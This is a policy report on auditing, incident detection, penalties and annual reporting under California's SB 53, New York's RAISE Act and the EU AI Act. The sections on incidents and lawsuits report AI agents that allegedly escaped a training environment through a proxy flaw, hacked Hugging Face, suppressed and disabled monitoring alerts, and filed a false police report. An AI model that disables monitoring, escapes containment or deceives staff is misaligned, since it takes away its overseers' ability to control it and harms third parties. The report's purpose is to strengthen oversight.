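| State assignment of auditors | A company cannot choose a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | The state needs to know which auditor suits which job |
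| Surcharge on audit fees | Raises public money that could pay for supervision | Does not change whom the auditor needs to please |
| Evaluators on site | They can see logs and unreleased models, and talk to engineers | They may come to see the developer's staff as colleagues |

The best evidence for having the state assign auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59 percent. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which auditors worked at randomly assigned factories, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone would repeat some of their measurements. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

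The experiment changed several things at once, so the gain may not be due to assignment alone. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement that a model is unlikely to help a terrorist. Even so, the result suggests that California should combine assignment with repeat testing. The state could assign an auditor to a developer for a non-renewable three-year term, at a fee set in advance. The developer could object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, such as recent work for a competitor, but could not choose the replacement.

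The panel proposed the surcharge to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If seven audits cost $2 million each, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $1.4 million a year, about the cost of a five-person office. Supervising auditors seems a better use of the money, at least until the office has enough staff. A flat charge per developer would work better than a percentage, because a percentage rewards companies for buying cheaper audits and raises nothing when a nonprofit audits for free.

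On-site evaluators would be valuable because developers use some models internally for months before releasing them and may never release others. The evaluators should report directly to the state and move to another developer after a year or two.

### What financial auditing needed

American law has required public companies to have independent auditors since the 1930s, but for decades the profession mostly supervised itself. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. A month later another large accounting firm, Deloitte, published a review that found Andersen's quality controls adequate. The big firms reviewed one another, so each had a reason to avoid criticizing the others harshly.

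Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. It selects individual audits and examines the auditor's evidence. The act also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to audit clients and required independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor.

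Inspections still find many poor audits. In 46 percent of the audits that the board's inspectors reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The overall rate is probably lower, because inspectors partly target risky audits. Still, these failures came two decades after the reforms, under a regulator with a budget of nearly $400 million.

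The regulator also needed protection from the auditors. KPMG, another large firm, hired a former board employee and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for staff cheating on training exams.

AB 1405 gives GovOps a registry and a complaints process, but no duty to inspect auditors routinely. GovOps could use its rulemaking power to make registered auditors accept inspections, and should not reveal which audits it will inspect until inspectors arrive. It should also create penalties milder than removal from the registry, such as barring one evaluator or making the firm repeat an audit at its own expense. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four large accounting firms, which made it harder for officials to threaten any of them with closure. If only three organizations can audit frontier models, GovOps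 will have the same problem.

California could apply the requirements in a draft rule on data brokers to AI audits. According to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026), auditors could not rely mainly on managers' assurances or the existence of a written policy. Executives would have to certify under penalty of perjury that nobody tried to influence the audit. The privacy agency could also demand any audit report in writing. A similar power over AI audit reports would fill the largest gap in California's AI audit laws.

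### Would audits protect only the developers?

Some critics fear that certification would protect developers from lawsuits without making their models safer. That fear was reasonable under the first version of SB 813. LegiPlex's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* describes the bill's presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care, which would have helped them in court when their models caused harm. If an auditor had approved a chatbot in March and the developer's more capable internal model had hacked a hospital in May, the developer might have used the chatbot's certificate in its defense, even though the chatbot had nothing to do with the attack.

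The enacted law removes the presumption. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case, and GovOps must state publicly that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. This resolves most of the legal concern, but a certificate may still impress customers and jurors. Every public claim that a model has passed an audit should therefore name the version tested, the date and the dangers the auditor did not examine.

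Industry groups object that the state is acting too early. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the August amendments to SB 813 but called a state framework for verification organizations premature. According to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and said a registry without them would encourage poor audits and cause distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

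The Chamber is right about the registry, since a registration number could make an incompetent auditor look qualified. But delay alone would not produce standards or auditors. Few people will train as auditors if nobody has to buy audits, and Illinois will create steady demand for audits from 2028.

California could start with tasks evaluators can already do reasonably well, such as testing whether a model can break into a network and checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework. It could postpone harder judgements, such as whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, until methods improve. If too few qualified auditors apply, GovOps should audit fewer developers each year rather than admit weak applicants.

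## Finding unreported incidents and penalising violations

Outside auditors will find some incidents that developers did not report, but only Illinois requires audits, starting in 2028. Until then, an agency that only reads the filings it receives will miss these incidents.

Many incidents may go unreported. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Many of those incidents probably fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. The agency therefore has to find an incident and then work out whether the company had to report it.

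### Where leads come from

Employees are usually the first to know about an incident or violation. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and lets the employee sue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed strange traffic suggesting that a model had escaped would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected breach of the law, but a model's escape may not break any law.

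New York relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law already covers contractors and former employees, the two groups that California's November panel wanted to add. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Whether or not that is true, the agency should assume that some whistleblowers are frightened. It should let them answer its questions anonymously, and ask for details that would support a precise demand to the company later, such as a date, a project name or the title of an internal ticket. The demand should be broader than the tip. If only four people knew about a ticket, asking for that ticket would almost identify the source, so the agency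 should ask for every ticket of the same severity over three months.

Victims are another source of information about unreported incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. But most victims will not know that an AI agent was responsible, or that there is an office they can report it to. A detective who receives a false tip, for example, has no reason to call an AI regulator. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a separate lawsuit, cites a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

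Victims often report incidents to other officials. Companies must notify California's Attorney General of data breaches that affect more than 500 Californians, and listed companies must disclose material cyber incidents to the federal securities regulator. Cal OES could search both sets of notices each month for signs of AI agents, such as hundreds of coordinated intrusions from rented servers. It should also ask foreign agencies what developers have told them, since OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare break-in.

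Companies also reveal incidents in their own publications. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI said in October it had found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If any agent did this by deceiving staff, the deception clause might apply, and the exception for evaluations would be hard to invoke because OpenAI had deployed the agents. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one, but Cal OES can check in a few minutes. Its staff should look for incidents in every system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), technical report and safety blog post, and record whether they found a matching report and, if not, why.

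An agency with two lists of incidents can estimate how many appear on neither, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year and outsiders independently find 10, four of which the developers also reported. Developers then reported 40 percent of the incidents that outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 50 in total, of which about 24 are on neither list.

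The estimate is rough, because an overlap of two instead of four would raise it to 100. It is also probably too low, since a spectacular incident is likely to appear on both lists. Even so, it would give legislators a better idea of compliance than the number of reports alone. Staff should count only incidents that meet the legal definition.

### What happened when New York City waited for complaints

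New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, mainly by responding to complaints, but it received only two.

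In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The auditors made test calls about automated hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and the operators failed to route three quarters of them correctly. The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance among them, and the auditors found at least 17 potential cases.

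The word "potential" matters because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides in the first instance whether its own tool does. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published bias audits and 13 had posted the required notices. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them. The same difficulty arises under SB 53 when a developer files nothing.

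Complaints failed in New York mainly because rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The people harmed by an AI agent may know even less. The hotline received few complaints and the weak reviews found almost no violations, which hid the problem because the department's records would look the same if compliance were good.

An AI office can check with little effort whether incident reports reach the right staff quickly and whether its reviewers miss problems. Once a quarter, someone outside the unit should file a test report through the public portal and time how long it takes to reach a person who understands it. A second reviewer should also recheck a few of the developers that the first reviewer passed. If the second reviewer keeps finding problems that the first one missed, the office needs better training or a better checklist.

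### From suspicion to sanction

Each step puts more pressure on the company and requires more evidence, so the agency should normally start by asking a question. If the company has an innocent explanation, hearing it at that stage saves both sides months.

| Step | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Cal OES or the Attorney General | DIGIT or the Attorney General | AI Office, which may open a "structured dialogue" |
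| Formal demand | Attorney General, by subpoena | Attorney General, by subpoena; DIGIT, if it makes a rule requiring answers | Commission, by a request for information |
| Investigation | Attorney General | Attorney General, sometimes after a referral from DIGIT | AI Office, which can test the model and appoint independent experts |
| Settlement | Attorney General | Attorney General | Commission, which can make a provider's commitments binding |
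| Sanction | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues; DFS for registration failures | Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |

Before or along with the first question, the agency should ask the company to preserve its logs, because a company that deletes them on a normal schedule may destroy the evidence without meaning to. Suppose Cal OES reads that a developer's internal agents disabled a monitoring tool and finds no incident report. On the first day it asks the developer to keep the logs. On the third it sends four questions:

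- When did staff first notice the behaviour?
- What did the agents do to the tool, and what did staff believe was happening at the time?
- Was this part of an evaluation, and if so, what did the test plan say?
- Who decided not to report it, and why?

If the developer has not answered after ten working days, Cal OES refers the file to the Attorney General.

The referral is necessary because SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand answers. A general California statute lets the head of each state department issue subpoenas on matters within the department's jurisdiction. It is unclear whether that statute covers Cal OES, which is an office under the governor, or extends to AI incidents. Cal OES's lawyers should determine this before the office needs to issue a subpoena.

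To win a penalty for non-reporting, the Attorney General has to show that the event met the legal definition, that the developer discovered it and that the deadline passed. The first two are the hardest to prove, and both depend on internal documents. IRMI notes that in New York a large developer may also argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

In a settlement, the Attorney General could accept a smaller payment if the developer searched its records for every reportable incident since the law took effect, filed the missing reports and let an outside expert check the search. If the developer found 15 more incidents, other companies could learn far more from them than from a $1 million payment.

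### The Midas Project's complaint

The first prominent claim that a company had broken SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that compared public documents. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, committed the company to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models assigned no tiers, although SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework.

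OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

It is easy to verify that the tiers are missing, but harder to settle whether their absence broke the law, because OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. If so, its transparency reports may have left out part of a risk assessment that the law required it to summarise. If OpenAI did not assign tiers, the problem is worse, because it apparently failed to follow its own framework. A single request for the internal assessments, with their dates, would show whether it had assigned them.

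The claim remains an allegation. At $1 million per violation, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Any researcher can make the same comparison in an afternoon, and the state should do so for every release.

### California's case against OpenAI

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

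On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

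The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53, and the complaint's title page does not cite that act. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

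Bonta may have had good reasons to avoid relying on SB 53. Cal OES had already told legislators that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, so if Bonta had claimed that OpenAI should have reported it, he would have contradicted another part of the state government. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements to customers and careless testing, whether or not anyone had to file a report. But the state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and if any of those were in its published safety framework, breaking them could violate SB 53 directly.

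According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) and other news reports, the state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits and penalise each defendant $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. But courts can count misleading statements instead, and large companies make many of them. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The older law could therefore cost OpenAI much more than SB 53.

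OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company points to the technical report and independent investigation it published, the organisations it notified and the safeguards it has since strengthened.

No court has ruled on these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. According to the state, the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI. It refers to losses of control rather than confirmed cyberattacks. It is better evidence than a rumour, since OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it, but nobody outside the company has published a full list. Now that the state has sued, it can demand documents through the court and question OpenAI's employees under oath.

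### The Commission's information requests

The European Commission sent its first binding information requests in late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

The Commission can request information from a provider to assess whether it is complying, without accusing it of a violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

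The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the same maximum as for breaking the underlying rules. If a provider answered the Commission the way California alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas, the answer alone could lead to such a fine. In California, the usual remedy for an inadequate answer is to ask a judge to order a better one.

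### Do the penalties deter concealment?

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The EU allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of reporting an incident with the expected penalty for hiding it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The cost of reporting includes staff time, awkward questions, lost customers and perhaps a delayed product. The table assumes that reporting costs 0.1 percent of annual revenue and that the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, the share of incidents that outsiders found in the earlier example (10 of about 50). The smaller company's revenue is just over $500 million,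 so it counts as a large developer.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.0025% |
| Cost of reporting | $500,000 | $40 million |
| Expected penalty in California, or for a first violation in New York | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected penalty for a later violation in New York | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected penalty in the EU | About $3.4 million | $240 million |
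| Chance of getting caught at which a $1 million penalty equals the cost of reporting | 50% | No chance is high enough |
| The same for the EU's maximum fine | About 3% | About 3% |

In California, both companies would save money by hiding the incident. Better detection could change the smaller company's decision, but not the larger one's, since reporting would cost it $40 million and the penalty would be only $1 million even if detection were certain. A company that gets caught would also suffer most of the costs it hoped to avoid. With a 20 percent chance of detection, including the full $40 million raises the larger company's expected cost of concealment to $8.2 million, still far less than the cost of reporting.

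The penalty by itself would have to be about $200 million, or 0.5 percent of revenue, to deter the larger company if the chance of detection were 20 percent. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which is also too little. A fixed sum large enough to deter the biggest developers could ruin a company that had just crossed the threshold, so California and New York would do better to set penalties as a percentage of revenue, as the EU has.

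The total penalty also depends on the number of violations. If a company hid 80 reportable incidents and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty in California would be $80 million. Repeated concealment would therefore be riskier than a single lapse, provided that someone finds the whole pattern.

### What the sum leaves out

For a large developer, the penalty is probably a small part of the cost of getting caught. Customers may leave, particularly banks and governments that have given its agents access to their systems. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and proof that it had hidden an incident could help them persuade a jury. A court order that stopped a developer from testing its most capable models for three months could cost it far more than any penalty in either state's law.

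Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's civil penalties, and the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations. But on 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order rather than damages. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice, which may be difficult for organisations whose systems no agent entered.

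The threat of lawsuits also discourages reporting, since an honest report may help the people suing. A developer with many lawsuits pending might therefore have more reason to conceal an incident than one with none.

The calculation also depends on the company knowing about the incident. A company cannot report an incident it has not discovered, so a penalty for failing to report gives it no reason to look for incidents and might discourage it from looking. Regulators therefore need to penalise poor monitoring as well. They can already do so when a developer fails to carry out monitoring it promised in its safety framework.

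The Attorney General could publish a leniency policy for companies that find an incident late, as competition authorities do for cartel members who confess. A developer that reported before anyone asked might pay nothing for an honest mistake and a tenth of the usual penalty for a deliberate delay. The discount would end once the agency sent its first question. The policy would be most useful in the first year or two, when developers are still finding missed incidents in old logs.

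Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large developers. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trained a frontier model could hide a fatal incident without owing a penalty under either act. The Attorney General might be able to pursue the company under general consumer law, but legislators should extend the penalty for non-reporting to every frontier developer.

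## Publishing the annual report

Agencies keep individual incident reports confidential, so the yearly report is the only regular account most legislators and members of the public will see. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that studying real incidents can help resolve political and factual disagreements about AI. Publishing the total number of incidents alone would do little to inform later laws or resolve those disagreements, but there are so few companies that almost any added detail could identify one of them.

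### What the agencies must produce

The California duties come from SB 53, and the New York ones from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026).

| Who reports | First report | Contents | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 1 January 2027 | Anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed | Legislature and governor |
| California Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | The same for whistleblower reports from covered employees | Legislature and governor |
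| New York's DIGIT | 1 January 2028 | The same as Cal OES, plus anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety, recommended changes to the act and other relevant developments | The governor and eight legislators, from both parties |

Illinois follows by 1 January 2029. California's Department of Technology also owes its separate review of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027.

None of these reports has appeared yet. California's online register of agency reports has entries for the first two, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* and *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In August 2026 both entries showed a due date of 1 January 2027 and no filed report. The portal page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, had no incident figures in May. The EU's AI Act does not require the Commission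 to publish yearly figures on serious incidents involving general-purpose models, and the AI Office does not appear to have published any.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the agencies to send their reports to officials but don't expressly require them to publish anything. The agencies should still publish each report on the day they send it.

Cal OES's annual report must cover incidents it has "reviewed" since its last report, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. A backlog of unreviewed reports would therefore make the year look safer than it was. Cal OES can prevent this by also publishing how many reports it received and how many it has yet to review.

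Both states forbid the agency to include anything in the report that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but this does not cover information that would only embarrass a developer. SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized", so Cal OES has to decide how hard it should be for a reader to work out which company had an incident.

### Anonymity with seven developers

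Suppose the law covers seven developers, A to G, and Cal OES reviews three losses of control and two thefts of model weights in a year. All five incidents injured someone, as California's definition requires. Developer A had the three losses of control and has already announced them. B and C each had one theft and told only Cal OES. The draft report reads "Loss of control, 3; stolen weights, 2".

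Anyone can subtract A's three incidents from the total and conclude that the other six developers reported no loss of control. A journalist still cannot tell where the thefts happened, but B filed one of the two theft reports, so it knows the other came from one of its six rivals. If B has heard that a contractor it shares with C dismissed someone for copying files, it can guess that C filed the other report.

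Even the number of companies that filed reports can help B work out who suffered the other theft. If Cal OES also discloses that three companies filed, B can rule out A, because the third company must have reported the remaining theft. If A had suffered the second theft instead of C, only two companies would have filed, and B would have known for certain that A had lost its weights.

Cal OES could try four ways of hiding the companies better:

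| Method | What readers see | What they can still work out | What the report loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide counts from one to four, and the total | "Fewer than 5" for both types | A's announcement means there were three or four losses of control | The difference between one theft and four |
| Merge the categories | "Loss of control or stolen weights, 5" | Two incidents happened besides A's three | Whether companies need better monitoring or better security |
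| Pool three years | One total, published after the third year | Little, if no earlier report gave a yearly figure | Any early sign of a trend |
| Name companies that consent | "A, 3 losses of control; unnamed companies, 2 thefts" | As much about the thefts as before | Balance, because companies with mild incidents are likelier to agree |

Hiding small counts works well for large populations, such as Medicare patients, where the federal agency that runs the program withholds counts of one to ten. With only seven developers, nearly every count is small, so the same rule would leave Cal OES with an almost empty report. Hiding only the smallest count also fails if the report still gives the total. If the total is 5 and the only other count is 3, readers can work out that the hidden count is 2.

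Pooling figures from two years may not satisfy a law that requires a report every year. It also fails to hide the annual counts if an agency has already published one of the years separately. If the first report gives 5 incidents and the second gives a two-year total of 9, readers can work out that the second year had 4.

Consent doesn't make named information anonymous, so an agency that wants to mention A should cite A's own announcement instead.

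On balance, Cal OES should publish exact counts by broad type and accept that rivals will learn a little. B would learn that another developer has also lost its weights, which might prompt B to check its own security. Cal OES can leave out the month, the city, the number of victims and the contractor's role, which are the details that would identify C. It should also avoid tables that combine several facts. A table that divided the five incidents by two types, three levels of severity and four quarters would have 24 cells, and most of the incidents would be the only one in their cell.

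From 2028, readers will also be able to compare different states' reports. If California reports two thefts and New York reports one for the same period, a reader might try to identify the developer behind the additional theft by looking for one that does not operate in New York. The two offices should therefore compare drafts, as far as their confidentiality rules allow.

The Attorney General has a harder job, because a whistleblower's managers already know who worked on what. "One employee alleged that a developer had falsified a biological weapons test" might identify the only scientist who objected to the test. The Attorney General should publish the number of reports and their general subject, and withhold details that only insiders would recognise. Readers will also want to know how many whistleblower reports concern incidents that Cal OES has already counted. The two agencies should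 publish that number only when it would not reveal to a developer that one of its employees had contacted the state. Developer A would learn this, for example, if all the reports concerned incidents already counted.

### What to put in the report

With the same five incidents, the main page could look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Loss of control, 3; stolen weights, 2 |
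| Severity | One person injured, 4; several people injured, 1 |
| From event to discovery | A week or less, 3; longer, 2 |
| From discovery to report | On time, 4; late, 1 |
| Who noticed first | The developer, 3; someone else, 2 |
| Companies that filed | 3 of 7 |
| Agency action | Questions sent, 5; other organisations warned, 2; referred to the Attorney General, 1 |
| Open files | 2 |

A company's delay in discovering incidents reflects how well it monitors its models, while its delay in reporting them reflects how well it follows the law. Averages mislead when there are so few cases. For example, discovery delays of 1, 2, 5, 30 and 61 days average about 20 days, although the company noticed three of the five incidents within a week.

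Agencies that can get the figures should also include the time from discovery to containment, since a company can detect an incident before stopping it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports, citing the state's complaint, that an agent allegedly escaped from an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026. The company allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Agencies should also record who noticed each incident first. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, was first to notice the July attack, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster.

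Every count in the annual report needs a definition. The Hugging Face attack was one incident, but about 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face's reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions. The state's figure of 80 losses of control at OpenAI is also easy to misread. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could take to mean 80 attacks of the same kind.

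The section on lessons will probably be the most useful to other developers. According to the California Assembly privacy committee's account of the July attack, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, the software that connected their test environment to the internet. An agency could write: "Agents escaped through software meant to restrict their internet access. Developers should attack this software themselves before each test, and should be able to cut the connection entirely." An engineer could act on this advice, and it doesn't name OpenAI or explain how to exploit the flaw. If the flaw might exist elsewhere, the agency should warn other developers immediately instead of waiting for the annual report.

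The report should also list the legal phrases that caused trouble. An entry might read, "Four companies asked whether an increase in risk was 'material', and how two events were handled depended on the answer." New York's office can also recommend a change to the act. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to make recommendations, but the agency can still tell legislators which words companies found unclear.

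If California widens its definition of a reportable incident, as the governor's November panel recommended, the next annual total will rise even if nothing else changes. For at least the first year, Cal OES should publish the total under both definitions, such as "12 incidents, of which 2 would have counted under the old definition". When a company discovers an incident from an earlier year, the agency should correct that year's total, so that better detection isn't mistaken for a rise in incidents.

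### What a zero would mean

Cal OES may have few or no incidents to report in January. Mission Local reported that the agency told legislators the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, but the Institute for Law & AI says that whether it was is "far from clear" under the laws of all three states.

A count of zero reported incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that what happened fell below the reporting threshold, or that companies did not report it. The threshold is a plausible explanation in California because legislators raised it while drafting SB 53. According to the California Assembly committee's list of amendments, they limited some kinds of reportable incident to cases where someone or something had been harmed.

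An annual report could also show zero incidents by chance. If incidents happened independently at an average rate of one a year, about 37 percent of years would have none. Underreporting can be just as hard to detect. If developers reported each incident with a probability of 40 percent, three incidents would produce no reports about a fifth of the time.

Some extra figures would help readers tell these explanations apart. In this invented comparison, seven developers file no incident reports in any of the three cases:

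| | Little happened | The threshold was high | Companies kept quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that signed a statement of completeness | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Internal-use risk summaries received, out of 28 expected | 28 | 27 | 15 |
| Events below the threshold that companies described voluntarily | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| Events that outsiders found | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Of those, events that staff think were reportable | 0 | 0 | 4 |

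In a statement of completeness, an executive confirms that the company searched its records and reported every reportable incident it found. All seven developers can sign the same statement, whether or not they had an incident. A statement that the company had no incidents would be riskier, because if the agency named six companies that had signed one, everyone would know that the seventh had something to report. California could only request statements of completeness, while New York could probably require them by rule.

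The row for outside discoveries is the most informative, but it can be incomplete. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control while telling investigators about more than 80. If so, a count of the public reports would have missed about two thirds. A company that hid its incidents well enough could produce the figures in the table's first column, so an agency should never describe a zero as proof of safety.

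### The crash reports on automated driving

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Its order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a person supervises. NHTSA publishes the reports, including the companies' names, in spreadsheets.

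These reports have helped NHTSA find problems. It opened an investigation of Waymo's driverless cars in 2024, partly on the basis of crash reports, after some had hit gates and chains. Waymo later recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles. NHTSA also fined Cruise, another driverless-car company, $1.5 million for leaving out of its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

The first release, in June 2022, also showed how easily people misread raw counts. It listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. News reports emphasised that Tesla accounted for about 70 percent, which made its system look the most dangerous. But NHTSA had warned that it didn't know how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system switched on. Many Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers hear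 about a crash only if a customer complains. Readers could not tell from the count alone whether Tesla's share reflected worse technology, more driving or better detection of crashes.

AI incident counts will have the same problem. Suppose developer X reports four incidents in 20 million hours of agent use, and Y reports one in 1 million hours. X has four times as many incidents but only a fifth of Y's rate. The rate is also a rough measure, since an hour in a sealed test environment is much safer than an hour with access to a bank's computers. X may also have searched its logs more thoroughly. OpenAI found some of its incidents by reviewing billions of past runs, and a developer that had never reviewed its runs would have had fewer to disclose.

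An agency that publishes anonymous totals can't give a rate for each company, but it could ask developers for their hours of agent use and publish the combined figure. If incidents doubled while use grew tenfold, legislators should know both numbers. The agency should put any warning about comparisons directly under the table, because readers will copy the table without the rest of the report.

NHTSA changed its reporting thresholds in 2025, so analysts have to be careful when comparing later crash totals with earlier ones.

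### Whether to name companies

People who want incident reports to name companies argue that anonymity is unfair to careful developers. If Cal OES reports a theft of model weights without naming the company, customers may suspect all seven companies and have no way to avoid the one with poor security. Naming the company would also give it more reason to fix the problem before the next report and let researchers check its account against other evidence.

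The argument against naming companies is that they will report less, and write less in each report, if they expect to be named in the news. This would do the most harm where a company has discretion, for example over whether an event was "material". Naming companies could also punish the developer with the best monitoring, because it finds the most incidents.

Publicity has not stopped organizations from reporting in comparable systems. Minnesota has published serious medical errors by named hospital since 2005, and its hospitals still report several hundred a year. Car companies also still report crashes to NHTSA under their own names. Both systems are mandatory, so they don't show how many reports a voluntary system that named the reporting organizations would receive. They also don't show how many events hospitals and car companies leave out.

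NHTSA names the company involved in a crash but lets it ask to withhold the written account as confidential business information. Tesla has often done this, so readers learn whose car crashed but not why. For AI incidents, it seems better to publish the explanation and withhold the company's name, since the explanation is more useful to other developers.

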